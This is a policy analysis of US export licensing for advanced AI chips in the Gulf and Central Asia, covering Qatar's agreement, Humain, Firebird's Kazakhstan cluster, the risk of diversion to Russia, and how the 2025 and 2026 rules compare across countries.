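Qatar's November 2026 agreement covers up to 300,000 chips, the largest publicly announced quantity for any Gulf state that still relies on licences. Its national AI company, QAI, can receive up to 100,000 of them, nearly three times the number approved for Humain a year earlier, although Qatar has less than a tenth of Saudi Arabia's population.

No chip deliveries under the agreement have been publicly reported. If all 300,000 chips were GB300s, they would need about 600 to 750 megawatts, including servers and cooling. QAI would also need to find customers.

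QAI, which belongs to Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investment company Brookfield in December 2025 to build AI infrastructure. Microsoft and Google already operate cloud regions (groups of data centres that serve local customers) in Qatar, so the American companies due to run the rest of the chips would have existing infrastructure to build on. Qatar also joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI and chip supply chains, in January 2026, but membership does not replace a licence.

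### Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman

No licence for a large AI cluster in Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman appears to be public. Licences are confidential, so suppliers may have obtained some, particularly for universities, oil companies or American cloud providers.

| Country | American cloud presence | Public approval for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | Microsoft and Google have announced cloud regions | None known |
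| Bahrain | Amazon has operated a region since 2019 | None known |
| Oman | Amazon has a small site in Muscat, linked to its Bahrain region | None known |

A cloud region does not prove that a country has advanced AI chips. Most cloud services run on ordinary processors that BIS does not control in the same way as advanced AI chips, so a company can open a region with few GPUs or none. Amazon planned to open a Saudi region by the end of 2026, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026), but its opening would not by itself show that Saudi Arabia has advanced chips.

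None of the three countries seems to have a state AI company with plans on the scale of Humain or QAI. Bahrain signed a security and technology agreement with the United States in 2023 that did not set a quantity of chips. A bank in Manama or a telecoms company in Muscat that wants a few GPU servers can probably get a licence under the presumption of approval that has applied since 2023. The buyer's main difficulty may be finding a supplier willing to handle the paperwork for a small order.

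### Electricity and buildings

At 2 to 2.5 kilowatts each, 35,000 GB300s need 70 to 88 megawatts. Humain expects its NVIDIA cloud to have less than half that much power in 2027. The size of its licence therefore probably does not limit Humain at the moment, although security conditions may have delayed deliveries in ways outsiders cannot see.

In November 2026 Humain signed loans of up to $667 million from Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). About $293 million will buy GPUs for roughly 25 megawatts, and $373 million will pay for substations, transmission lines and grid connections for up to 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that power connections will become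 scarcer than chips. That is plausible, but a company expecting plenty of both would still order the substations first, because they take years to build and last for decades, while GPUs lose value quickly.

Humain wants 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that it has begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, with the Saudi developer DataVolt. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has a preliminary agreement to take half of that first phase, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that in October Humain was also seeking a contractor for another 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, worth about $1 billion. Since Humain was still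 looking for a contractor, even an unlimited chip licence would not have filled the Riyadh building for a long time.

### The conflict with Iran

Data centres became targets in the 2026 war. In March Amazon reported that drone strikes had hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike nearby had damaged one in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted cloud services in both countries.

A large AI cluster is harder to protect than ordinary cloud services. A cloud company can keep copies of a bank's data in several places, but training a model usually requires thousands of GPUs close together. One strike could destroy equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Insurers and lenders will take this into account, and some customers may prefer to rent GPUs elsewhere.

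Licensing slows recovery when servers are threatened or lost. A Bahraini operator that moved its servers to Riyadh for safety would be reexporting them, which normally requires American permission. A company that lost its chips might also need a new licence to replace them, because BIS authorises a specific quantity. Operators in the region would benefit from asking for emergency relocation and replacement rights when their suppliers first apply for a licence.

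Oxagon, on the Red Sea, is farther from Iran than sites on the Gulf coast but still within range of missiles from Iran and from the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen.

### The turmoil at NVIDIA

Jensen Huang has been closely involved in NVIDIA's Gulf business. Soliman told Hancock that the relationship would survive if he left, because the deals rest on agreements between governments, but would lose some momentum. In that case, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected NVIDIA to honour its contracts, pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer spectacular new deals.

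The larger risk for Gulf buyers is that the scandal makes Washington more cautious. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the November rule on remote access as the first policy response to the scandal. Members of Congress from both parties have also called for chip controls in the annual defence bill. One proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. Honest Gulf operators could accept this requirement, and it might even help them by making diversion easier to rule out.

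So far there is little sign of a freeze. The Commerce Department announced its agreement with Qatar less than two weeks after the news of Huang's departure. The department had presumably been negotiating it for months, so Humain's next request for chips will be a better test.

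## Individual licences for Kazakhstan and the rest of Central Asia

The US government has licensed Firebird, an American data-centre company, to send 45,000 NVIDIA GPUs to Kazakhstan. Firebird plans to start selling computing power from the Kazakhstan site in the third quarter of 2027. No other licence for a large AI cluster in Central Asia is publicly known.

All five Central Asian republics are in Country Group D:1, so suppliers need an individual licence to ship even one data-centre GPU there. Kazakhstan also shares a customs union and a border of about 7,600 kilometres with Russia, which has few advanced chips and wants more.

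### How well documented the licence is

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not published the licence, which is normal. The number of GPUs comes from an NVIDIA blog post, which ServerNews' *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA* (2026) summarised on 23 October. In August, the Kazakh outlets Astana Times (*Kazakhstan Emerges as Firebird AI Market With Data Center Valley Project*, 2026) and DKNews (Korzhumbayev, *NVIDIA Founder Says Kazakhstan Is Emerging as Part of Global AI Infrastructure*) had reported that BIS had authorised exports for the project, but neither gave a quantity.

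NVIDIA described the chips as "Grace Blackwell", a name that covers both the GB200 and the GB300. GB300s are more likely, because the Kazakh government named that model when it announced the project. Their total processing performance (TPP) would be 2.7 billion, compared with 1.8 billion for GB200s. The higher figure is more than three times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to Kazakhstan for three years and about 30% more than the Commerce Department approved for Saudi Arabia's Humain in November 2025.

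### The Ekibastuz project

Firebird is building in Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-station city in northern Kazakhstan, on a site called Data Center Valley. Its partner is Kazakhtelecom, the country's largest telecoms company, which is state-controlled. The first stage has a capacity of 125 megawatts. At 2 to 2.5 kilowatts each, 45,000 GB300s need 90 to 113 megawatts, so the licence appears to cover this stage and little else. Firebird wants to reach about 500 megawatts in a second phase, but no licence for that phase is public.

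The agreements date from 15 June 2026. Zhaslan Madiyev, the minister for artificial intelligence, described a $10 billion investment and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, including GB300s and NVIDIA's later Vera Rubin chips, in the Government of Kazakhstan's *Data Center Valley* (2026). No licence is publicly known yet for more than half of those GPUs.

Madiyev did not give a date for the 100,000. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan and U.S. AI Companies Sign Agreements Worth $10 Billion* (2026) linked the project to a line in Firebird's press release about passing 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2027. But in the version in Massis Post's *Firebird and the Government of Kazakhstan Sign $10 Billion Strategic Agreements* (2026), that line follows a passage about Firebird's site in Armenia.

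The deal is worth "up to" $10 billion, according to *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* (Stan, 2026), but the full amount has not been committed. The first phase accounts for about $5 billion, as the Times of Central Asia reported, and in June the partners were still discussing how to spend the other half.

Firebird's Kazakh subsidiary will obtain and finance the computers, while Kazakhtelecom will supply power, cooling and network connections, according to Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan, Firebird Ink $10 Billion AI Deal With Nvidia Support*. Kazakhtelecom's chairman, Bagdat Mussin, called the project a joint venture, but the partners have not published their shares in it. Firebird's investors include the American cloud company CoreWeave, and NVIDIA has said it intends to invest.

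Firebird's customers are also unknown. Mussin said that the company already had service agreements with "major global players", and Madiyev expected at least $3 billion a year in export revenue. With 100,000 GPUs, that is $30,000 per GPU a year, or about $3.40 an hour if every GPU is rented all the time. The estimate is possible but leaves little room for idle GPUs or falling prices. According to the Astana Times, Kazakhstan has also discussed the wider site with Microsoft, OpenAI, G42 and the Emirati state investor Mubadala, but these talks don't show that any of them is a Firebird customer.

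### Kazakhstan's other AI computers

Kazakhstan already had advanced AI chips before Firebird arrived. In July 2025, the state launched a supercomputer with NVIDIA H200s for universities, start-ups and companies. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but more memory. Kazakhtelecom opened a separate commercial system the same year. TelecomTV's *Kazakhtelecom launches the first commercial sovereign AI factory in Central Asia* gives its announced speed as 56.4 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, equivalent to fewer than 60 H200s. The system has since grown to 400 H200s and 480 B300s in Astana and Almaty, with a total of about 32 million TPP.

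The suppliers should have needed licences for all these chips, but none of those licences is public.

Several companies presented further plans around the time NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Astana on 23 October 2026. Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh financial group, said it was ordering up to 300 servers with B300 chips for a $2 billion "Sovereign AI Hub", according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report. At eight GPUs per server, 300 servers would hold 2,400 GPUs, or 130 million TPP. Cutler's *Kazakhstan Turns from Pipelines to Processors* (2025) had described a $2 billion NVIDIA-linked plan with the same name ten months earlier.

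| System | Chips | Public licence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| State supercomputer | H200s, up to about 16 million TPP | None | Operating since July 2025 |
| Kazakhtelecom's own systems | 400 H200s and 480 B300s | None | Installed in Astana and Almaty |
| Firebird, first phase | 45,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs | Yes | Launch planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Firebird, second phase | Not published; about 500 MW in total | None | Planned, no date |
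| Kazakhtelecom's additions | Over 1,000 GPUs in Data Center Valley and over 1,000 on the Vera Rubin platform near Ekibastuz | None | Planned for 2027 |
| Freedom Holding | Up to 300 B300 servers | None | Placing the order in October 2026 |

### Why Washington would approve it

BIS has not explained its decision, but minerals are one likely reason, judging by the two governments' other dealings. On 25 June, ten days after the Firebird signing, Kazakhstan joined the US-led Pax Silica partnership, as Qatar had done in January. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) lists critical minerals first among the country's advantages, and the accompanying statement with Washington also covers data centres and access to computing power. An American company, Cove Capital, had already agreed to develop a tungsten mine in Kazakhstan for about $1.1 billion. Tungsten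 is used in weapons and machine tools, and China mines most of the world's supply.

The mine deal was one of several, worth about $17 billion in total, that Kazakh companies signed when President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev visited Washington in November 2025. The deals also covered up to 15 Boeing airliners. Refusing the chips a few months later would have soured a relationship that both presidents were presenting as a success.

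American negotiators had already used chips this way in the peace deal between Armenia and Azerbaijan, offering wider approvals of NVIDIA chips as an inducement, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips* (Constantin, 2026). Firebird built its first data centre in Armenia under an American licence, and Madiyev attended the opening in August. No similar deal with Kazakhstan is publicly known, but officials in Astana could see what Armenia had gained by cooperating.

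Energy probably explains Firebird's choice of Ekibastuz better than it explains the licence. The Kazakh government offers 300 megawatts now, room to expand to 1 gigawatt, and cheap electricity from local coal. Huang told his hosts they could "transform the energy into intelligence" and export that instead, the Astana Times reported in *NVIDIA CEO Sees Kazakhstan as Emerging AI Hub During First Visit* (2026). This is a good commercial argument for NVIDIA, which sells the equipment, but it gives BIS a reason to approve the site only if American companies need computing power they cannot get soon enough at home.

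If Washington refused a licence, Kazakhstan could turn to Chinese suppliers, and it has kept that option open. It has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, a Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation, according to AiSeek's *Firebird.ai Secures Nvidia Licence for 45,000 GPUs in Kazakhstan* (2026). AiSeek publishes machine-written news summaries, so its account needs some caution. AiSeek also reports that a draft State Department note warned that WAICO members might lose their place in Pax Silica, but that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Central Asian countries could work with anyone on AI infrastructure.

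Kazakhstan could hardly count on getting tens of thousands of Chinese chips for Ekibastuz instead, at least for now, because even Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, could not get a firm answer on access. Sberbank's head went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to the country's most advanced chips, and a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive.

### The risk that Russia benefits

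Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Belarus and Armenia belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, whose members trade without customs checks at their shared borders. A lorry can therefore take a server from Almaty to Russia without a customs declaration. BIS requires a licence for the shipment, but border officials are not required to check for one.

Controlled goods have already reached Russia through Central Asia. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Kazakhstan's recorded exports of advanced semiconductors to Russia rose from about $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. In July 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned several Kyrgyz companies for supplying Russia with electronics and other technology. Most of this trade was in small components, which are easier to hide than AI servers. But servers can be diverted too. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company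 had sent Russia more than 1,000 high-end Dell machines designed for AI.

Firebird's heavy, liquid-cooled racks would be hard to smuggle. The servers that Freedom Holding and Kazakhtelecom use are a better target for smugglers, because each holds eight GPUs, fits in a van and can run on its own. Renting the chips remotely is easier than smuggling them, since they never leave Kazakhstan.

Russia has more reason to rent data-centre capacity abroad than it did a year ago. Ukrainian drones attacked Russian data centres and supercomputers in 2026, and President Vladimir Putin then signed a decree allowing Russian companies to use foreign data centres if the security services agree. Sberbank and the technology company Yandex have not said whether they will.

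Tokayev went to Moscow on 26 November for Sberbank's annual AI conference. He told Putin that Russian companies in Kazakhstan "can rely on our comprehensive assistance", said that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome, and called Yandex the country's biggest employer. On 2 December the speaker of the Kazakh parliament, Aibek Dadebay, told Putin that the relevant ministries had instructions to work actively with Sberbank and other Russian organisations on AI, according to ПРАЙМ's *Казахстан будет работать со Сбербанком по вопросам цифровизации и ИИ* (2026).

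None of this proves that Kazakhstan intends to give Russia access to American chips. Sberbank makes its own language model, GigaChat, which a ministry could use for public services without renting Sberbank any GPUs. Kazakhstan also has ordinary reasons to stay on good terms with Russia, such as trade approaching $30 billion a year (Kemelova, 2026, *Tokayev, Putin Focus on AI Cooperation as Bilateral Trade Nears $30 Billion*). But the ministries that are to work with Sberbank also oversee the state's AI computers, so BIS would be right to ask how they will keep that work separate from those computers.

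American law treats Sberbank and Yandex differently. The United States imposed full blocking sanctions on Sberbank in April 2022, so Firebird, an American company, could not approve renting it any GPUs without Treasury permission. Kazakhtelecom is not American and has more freedom under those sanctions, but it could itself be sanctioned for helping Sberbank.

If no such sanctions apply to Yandex, the main limit on renting to it is BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP per data centre, which equals 200 GB300s. That is under half a per cent of the chips in Firebird's licence, but a lot by Russian standards. Yandex's fastest publicly ranked supercomputer, Chervonenkis, has 1,592 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips, which together are rated at about 500 petaFLOPS at 16 bits. Two hundred GB300s have the same rating, so a rental just small enough to avoid a BIS licence could add as much computing power as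 the best machine Yandex is known to own.

### Safeguards and Kazakhstan's reply

Firebird, NVIDIA and the Kazakh government do not appear to have published the licence's conditions. The conditions probably exclude Russian and Chinese customers, given where the site is, but there is no public confirmation of this.

The project's ownership offers some protection against violations. If Firebird's subsidiary owns the computers, American courts and regulators can reach the parent company, and Firebird has other sites that depend on its good standing with BIS. It plans 2 gigawatts of capacity in several countries by the end of 2028, so a violation in Ekibastuz could cost it far more than the Kazakh business is worth. The partners have not said who will control the accounts through which customers use the chips, and the protection would be weaker if Kazakhtelecom, as operator, did.

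Cutler wrote in December 2025 that Kazakhstan was emphasising transparency, security and cooperation with Western companies and agencies to reassure Washington about high-end hardware on its territory. In 2023, after complaints about re-exports, Kazakhstan introduced an online system for tracking goods that enter and leave the country. Freedom Holding's Russian-born chief executive, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties with Russia.

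These steps are useful, but they mostly address smuggling. They leave open what Russian companies will be able to do with computers inside Kazakhstan, the question Tokayev raised in Moscow. Kazakhstan could answer it by publicly committing to keep those companies off American chips, but it does not seem to have done so.

The US government still has time to ask for that commitment. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and Firebird has probably not yet received most of the GPUs, because the launch is planned for late 2027.

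### Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan

There appears to be no public record of data-centre AI chip purchases or licences for the other four republics. Kazakhstan received hundreds of H200s without any announcement of a licence, so small deliveries to its neighbours are possible.

| Country | Customs union with Russia? | Known data-centre plans | Public licence for advanced AI chips |
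|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | No | Technology park in Tashkent; large data centre in Karakalpakstan | None known |
| Kyrgyzstan | Yes | None known for AI on a large scale | None known |
| Tajikistan | No | None known for AI on a large scale | None known |
| Turkmenistan | No | None known for AI on a large scale | None known |

Uzbekistan is the most likely of the four to apply next. It is building its technology park in the capital and plans the larger data centre in Karakalpakstan, in the west, but the Times of Central Asia considers its AI sector less developed than Kazakhstan's. One advantage it has as an applicant is that it is outside the customs union, so goods going to Russia pass through customs. Another is that it has the largest population in the region, which gives a data centre more local customers.

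Kyrgyzstan would have a harder time, because it belongs to the customs union and some of its companies have recently come under American sanctions. A Kyrgyz bank that wanted two servers could still have a good case if it showed where it would keep them and who would use them. To approve a large commercial cluster, BIS would have to trust controls that have already failed for simpler goods.

### What a university or start-up can do instead

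The small-purchase exception of 2025 was probably never usable in Central Asia, so a university in Tashkent, for example, probably lost no lawful access when BIS abolished it. But before November 2026, BIS could have extended the exception to the region by adding a few words to one list, whereas now it would have to write a new exception.

Suppose the university wants one server with eight B300s. The server's TPP is 432,000, less than 2% of the exception's annual limit, but the supplier has to apply for a licence much as Firebird did. BIS charges no fee and has probably kept its presumption of approval for buyers like this one. The difficulty is persuading a supplier to do the paperwork and perhaps wait months for a single sale. Several universities could improve their chances by ordering together, with one application that names each as an end user. A supplier that has already delivered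 to Kazakhstan would be a sensible first choice.

Renting chips abroad is quicker than importing them under a licence. None of the five republics is under a US arms embargo, so the controls on remote access do not apply to their companies unless the parent company is based in an embargoed country or Macau. For example, a locally owned start-up in Bishkek can rent as many GPUs in Frankfurt as it can pay for.

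Renting is often cheaper too. Adapting an open model with 70 billion parameters to Kyrgyz, using 10 billion tokens of text, takes about 4.2 × 10²¹ operations. On H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, that is about 2,950 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the start-up would pay around $9,000, and eight rented GPUs would finish in about 15 days. Buying eight H100s at $30,000 each would cost $240,000, not counting the server, electricity or staff. Buying makes sense only if the start-up will keep the chips busy for a year or more.

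Even so, a hospital or ministry may have good reason to avoid a foreign cloud if it holds records that it cannot legally or safely send abroad, or if it worries about losing access in a political dispute. Kazakh institutions can turn to the state supercomputer or rent from Kazakhtelecom. They may also get some time on Firebird's machines, since the company plans a laboratory in Astana to support research and start-ups and has discussed education and computing with ISSAI, the AI institute at Nazarbayev University. Institutions in the other four republics would still be sending their data abroad if they used computers in Almaty, although Almaty is closer than Frankfurt.

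Gaming cards such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 are the easiest hardware to buy, because a lab in Dushanbe can probably still import them without applying for a licence. Two RTX 4090s have 48 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which takes 35 gigabytes. They are much less suited to training a large model, because they have no fast direct connection to each other. NVIDIA's old T4, a data-centre card with a TPP of about 1,040, is below all the control thresholds but is slow by current standards.

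Chinese chips are the riskiest choice. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone who uses certain advanced Chinese processors, including Huawei's Ascend 910 series, might violate American export rules because, it said, Chinese firms had probably designed or made them with US technology without permission. A university with no American suppliers might ignore the warning, but that would give BIS a reason to refuse a licence if the university later wanted NVIDIA chips. The university would also have to adapt software written for NVIDIA's chips, which takes engineers that a small institution may not have.

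## Which countries and companies gain under each route

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, India, Malaysia and Brazil in the same tier, with the same ceiling on chip imports. As of December 2026, an Indian company can buy data-centre chips without a licence, a Saudi company needs one, and in the UAE, Malaysia and Brazil the requirement depends on the buyer. In those three countries, American cloud companies have easier access than most local ones.

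### Eight countries under three sets of rules

The table applies to a local company that wants chips such as the B200 and has no parent in China, Russia or another arms-embargoed country. "Free" means the supplier needs no licence. "Exempt up to a limit" means the small-purchase exception covers up to 26.9 million in total processing performance (TPP) a year. "Barred" means the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have refused further licences.

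| Country | October 2023 rules | 2025 rule as written | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Licensed | Licensed up to the national ceiling, then barred | Free for named recipients; probably licensed for others |
| Saudi Arabia | Licensed | Licensed up to the national ceiling, then barred | Licensed |
| Qatar | Licensed | Licensed up to the national ceiling, then barred | Licensed |
| Kazakhstan | Licensed | Licensed up to the national ceiling, then barred | Licensed |
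| Uzbekistan | Licensed | Licensed up to the national ceiling, then barred | Licensed |
| India | Free | Exempt up to a limit, then licensed up to the ceiling, then barred | Free |
| Malaysia | Free | Exempt up to a limit, then licensed up to the ceiling, then barred | Licensed; free for US-headquartered companies |
| Brazil | Free | Exempt up to a limit, then licensed up to the ceiling, then barred | Licensed; free for US-headquartered companies |

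The first five countries have no exemption in the middle column because another section of the export regulations appears to have blocked it for them. The block would have applied only to companies that were not approved data-centre operators, because approved operators would have had their own limits.

The 2025 rule would have restricted India, Malaysia and Brazil almost as tightly as the Gulf and Central Asia. BIS dropped the rule, but eighteen months later, in November 2026, it imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia and Brazil, though not on India.

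Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan have needed licences throughout, but their relative position has changed. A Saudi company used to be at a disadvantage against a Malaysian one, which could order chips at once, but now both have to apply. Saudi Arabia has fallen behind the UAE, the first Arab country in the A:5 group of close partners (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). G42, the Emirati AI group, is as free to buy chips as an Indian company, at least until April 2027.

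The order of countries is different for an American company. Microsoft can equip sites in Mumbai, Abu Dhabi, Kuala Lumpur and São Paulo without a licence, but needs one in Riyadh, Doha, Almaty and Tashkent.

BIS has given little evidence for ranking countries this way. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the November rule does not explain for each of the five added countries why BIS considers it risky. BIS issued the rule during an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of violating export controls, but it did not name Megaspeed as the reason, and a case in Singapore would explain little about why Brazil was added.

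### A limit for each buyer

The small-purchase exception applied to "any individual ultimate consignee" (*Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking*, 2025), so a country's total purchases under it depended on how many separately owned organisations wanted chips and could pay for them.

Ten such buyers using their full quotas for three years would have received 807 million TPP, slightly more than one national allocation. India has far more than ten universities, banks and software companies that could use a cluster. If 200 of them had bought their full quotas over the same period, India would have received 16 billion TPP, or twenty national allocations, without a licence.

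If the exception had been usable in the Gulf and Central Asia, it would have helped private companies more than state ones. Many large Gulf companies belong to the same sovereign wealth fund and would probably have had to share one quota, while a private family business would have had its own. In Uzbekistan, the state still owns several of the largest banks and industrial companies, which could also have had to share a quota.

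### An equal ceiling for each country

Giving each country the same ceiling of 790 million TPP favours small economies. Relative to GDP, Uzbekistan would have been allowed roughly 30 times as much as India. Qatar, with about three million people, would have had the same limit as Brazil, with more than 200 million.

The countries with the largest building plans would have lost the most. The chips in a full allocation would draw only 40 to 80 megawatts, and by early 2025 foreign companies were already building hundreds of megawatts of data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the rule would have a limited impact on most countries and mainly affect the few able to build large AI data centres. That is a good defence of applying the ceiling to Uzbekistan, but not to Malaysia or the UAE.

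BIS would have approved universal operators, which were companies from favoured countries, for most of the world at once, but they could have placed only 7% of their AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country. This limit was hardest on smaller cloud companies with big foreign plans. Oracle, which had announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia three months earlier, called the rule "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry", according to Carnegie. Oracle is now one of the eight American companies on the UAE's list and faces no percentage limit there.

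### A list of names

The companies already on a list gain the most from it. BIS considers an applicant's record of complying with export controls, which a new company lacks. Eight of the ten companies on the UAE's list are American, and the other two belong to the same Emirati group. An Emirati start-up that rents GPUs from a listed company is paying a competitor that can get the hardware sooner.

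This advantage for large cloud companies is partly deliberate and predates the Trump administration. Carnegie explains that the officials who designed the 2025 rule wanted American cloud providers to control access to the chips because these companies could keep Chinese customers out. The officials also planned to let trusted local companies do the same.

The exclusion for US-headquartered companies in Malaysia and Brazil favours incumbents less than the UAE list does, because it covers a category instead of naming companies. A ten-person start-up from Texas qualifies as easily as Google does, whereas in the UAE it would have to apply to join the list or get a licence.

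### One negotiation at a time

Under case-by-case licensing, a government with something to offer does better. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a workshop memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, lists critical minerals, cheap energy, a large market and valuable local data as sources of leverage. It warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because companies then look for other suppliers.

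Qatar has capital and gas, and hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East. Kazakhstan has tungsten and coal power. The 2025 ceiling would have set the same total for Qatar and Uzbekistan. Qatar now has an agreement for up to 300,000 chips, while Uzbekistan has no publicly known approval.

Uzbekistan does have some leverage, though. It has uranium, copper and gold, and in 2025 its national airline ordered Boeing airliners worth billions of dollars. It probably has no large licence because nobody has proposed a large project there. A government needs a company to buy the chips as well as a deal with the US, and the Gulf states created their own buyers by founding Humain and QAI.

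NVIDIA does well under most of these arrangements because it sells the chips whether the buyer is Amazon, Humain or an Indian bank. It loses only when a limit stops a customer from buying, which explains why it strongly opposed the 2025 rule.

### The licences compared with the 2025 ceilings

Several single approvals exceed what the 2025 rule would have allocated to a whole country. The comparison requires some assumptions:

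- A GB300 in a 72-GPU rack has a TPP of 60,000, and a GB200 has 40,000.
- The Commerce Department's "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s refers to computing power, as Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) described it.
- The ceiling is 790 million TPP, or 1.58 billion for a country whose government had given the required assurances. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same two figures.
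- Firebird, the American company building in Kazakhstan, receives either GB300s or GB200s, because NVIDIA has not published the exact model.
- All of Qatar's chips are GB300s. This is the least certain assumption, since the agreement runs through 2028 and gives only a number of chips.

| Approval | GPUs | TPP (billion) | Multiple of 790 million | Multiple of 1.58 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (November 2025) | 35,000 GB300s | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
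| Humain (November 2025) | 35,000 GB300s | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Firebird in Kazakhstan, if GB300s | 45,000 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Firebird in Kazakhstan, if GB200s | 45,000 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| QAI's share of the Qatari agreement | Up to 100,000 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Qatar in total | Up to 300,000 | 18.0 | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The multiples are lower if only training matters, because a GB300 is no faster than a GB200 at 8 bits and would count as 40,000 TPP. Humain's 35,000 chips would then total 1.4 billion TPP, which is 1.8 times the standard ceiling and slightly below the doubled one.

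The multiples also overstate how much the Gulf champions have gained. Under the 2025 rule, G42 or Humain could have applied to become a national operator with its own cap. That cap would have been 1.58 billion TPP at the end of 2025 and 2.69 billion, enough for 35,000 GB300s, by the second quarter of 2026. Humain is not known to have installed nearly that many by then, so the cap probably would not have slowed it. The conditions for becoming a national operator might have slowed it, particularly the requirement to stop depending on Chinese network equipment.

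Firebird has gained more. As an American company it could have sought universal status, but to place 45,000 GPUs in Kazakhstan within the 7% limit, it would have needed about 643,000 similar GPUs worldwide, at least half of them in the United States. Firebird's known sites are in Armenia and Kazakhstan. It would therefore have needed a national approval, if BIS had been willing to give one to an American company, or ordinary licences under Kazakhstan's ceiling, which would have covered about 13,000 GB300s. Kazakhstan gained from the end of the 2025 rule because the project would have been very difficult while the rule applied.

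G42's figure is now out of date as a limit, because BIS put the company on the UAE's licence-free list in July 2026.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A data centre can make a country look rich in computing power even if local people hardly use it. How much the country benefits depends on who owns the chips, who rents them and how much of the capacity serves local users. Very little of this information is public.

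| Project | Owner of the chips | Known or planned users | Local share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Unclear; G42 is building the site, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it | OpenAI | Not published |
| Humain's NVIDIA cloud | Humain | Saudi Ministry of Commerce and others | Not published |
| Humain's 50-megawatt Vera Rubin project | Not stated | An unnamed US customer | Probably small |
| Firebird in Ekibastuz | Apparently Firebird's Kazakh subsidiary | Unnamed "major global players" | Not published |
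| Kazakhstan's state supercomputer | The state | Kazakh universities, start-ups and companies | Probably almost all |

Most of the large Gulf projects are meant to serve American users. The UAE framework reportedly reserved four-fifths of the chips for American companies, and the Qatari agreement reserves up to two-thirds for data centres that American companies run. An American customer is due to use more than half of the GPUs in Humain's October 2026 expansion. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*, a news summary, lists xAI as the first customer for Humain's planned data centre of about 500 megawatts.

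American companies can still serve local users. A Saudi hospital, for example, might rent GPUs from Amazon in Riyadh and keep its records in the country. But when an American AI company trains its own model in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati public gets about as much use out of it as people in Lisbon or Nairobi do.

Officials in Kazakhstan have described the Ekibastuz project as serving both domestic users and export customers, two aims that do not fit together well. Kemelova reported that the minister for artificial intelligence, Zhaslan Madiyev, spoke of creating a complete environment within the country for research and start-ups. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that researchers and start-ups in Armenia and Kazakhstan would get the computing they need. But the Government of Kazakhstan also expects at least $3 billion a year in exports from 100,000 GPUs. If a GPU rents for $5 an hour,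 those exports would take up about two-thirds of the available hours.

Huang sees Europe as the market for Kazakhstan's computing, according to Euronews' *Nvidia CEO sees Kazakhstan as potential AI hub for Europe* (2026), published after his October visit. Liang and Chen's *Can Kazakhstan really be Europe's AI factory?* (2026) connects the idea to Europe's search for alternatives to computing concentrated in the United States and Asia. Kazakhstan would then export computing much as it exports oil, except that a foreign company would own the most expensive equipment.

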